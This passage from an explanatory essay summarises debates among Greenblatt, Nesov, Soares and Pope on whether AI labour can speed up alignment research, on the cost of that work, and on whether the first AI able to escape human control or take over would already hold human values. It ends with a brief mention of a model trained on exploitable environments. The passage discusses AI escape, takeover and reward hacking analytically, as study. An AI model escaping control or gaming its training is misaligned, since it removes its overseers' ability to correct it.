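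Greenblatt was more hopeful about human-level AI than his objection to the extrapolation suggests. He argued that if people could safely get work from such systems, that work could greatly speed up safety research. But he worried that aligning AIs even one step smarter than humans might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years.

At 2,000 hours a year, 150,000 years of research would take 300 million hours. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for Claude's computing and $150 an hour for human researchers. If an hour of Claude's work were as useful as an hour of a top researcher's, the whole programme would cost about $1.2 billion, less than many companies spend on data centres. Claude's work almost certainly isn't that useful yet, and the estimate leaves out the cost of experiments. But if AI labour does become good enough, judging the results would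 be a bigger obstacle than money, because someone would have to decide which findings to trust.

Time is another constraint. Capability researchers can use the same cheap labour, and they usually get clearer feedback. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may appear only over days of agentic work. They think this would slow each experiment, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. In the discussion with Greenblatt, Vladimir Nesov argued that AIs working on alignment would be racing AIs working on other things, as human researchers do now. Greenblatt replied that alignment might still be solved first if a lasting solution takes less work than building an uncontrollable AI. He was somewhat optimistic, if developers could delay for one to three years at a critical point.

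### When a first theory meets a new regime

Soares expected trouble when an AI first has a real chance to escape human control. Until then, people can test their theories of how it thinks only on systems without that chance, or in simulations that a capable AI might recognize as simulations. Newton's mechanics held up in tests for two centuries but failed at very high energies. Scientists could learn from that failure and try again, but Soares thought people might not survive a comparable mistake about a superhuman AI.

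Pope answered that Soares had missed the order in which models learn. He argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so as models grow more capable they will become aligned before they become able to destroy civilisation. If he is right, the first AI able to take over would not want to, and safety would not depend on the theory alone working the first time it was tested. Pope also rejected comparisons with evolution, which Soares had used to argue that good behaviour in training proves little. He thought training and evolution work so differently that an outcome of one gives no reason to expect the same outcome from the other.

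*Some quick thoughts* accepts that a capable AI will easily learn what people value, but doubts that knowing this will make it care about those values. It also sees no reason for gradient descent to preserve early values as the AI develops more general abilities. Pope's reply therefore holds only if the AI acquires its values before those abilities and keeps those values through all later training. The model that Anthropic trained on exploitable environments is a small reason to doubt that the values would last.
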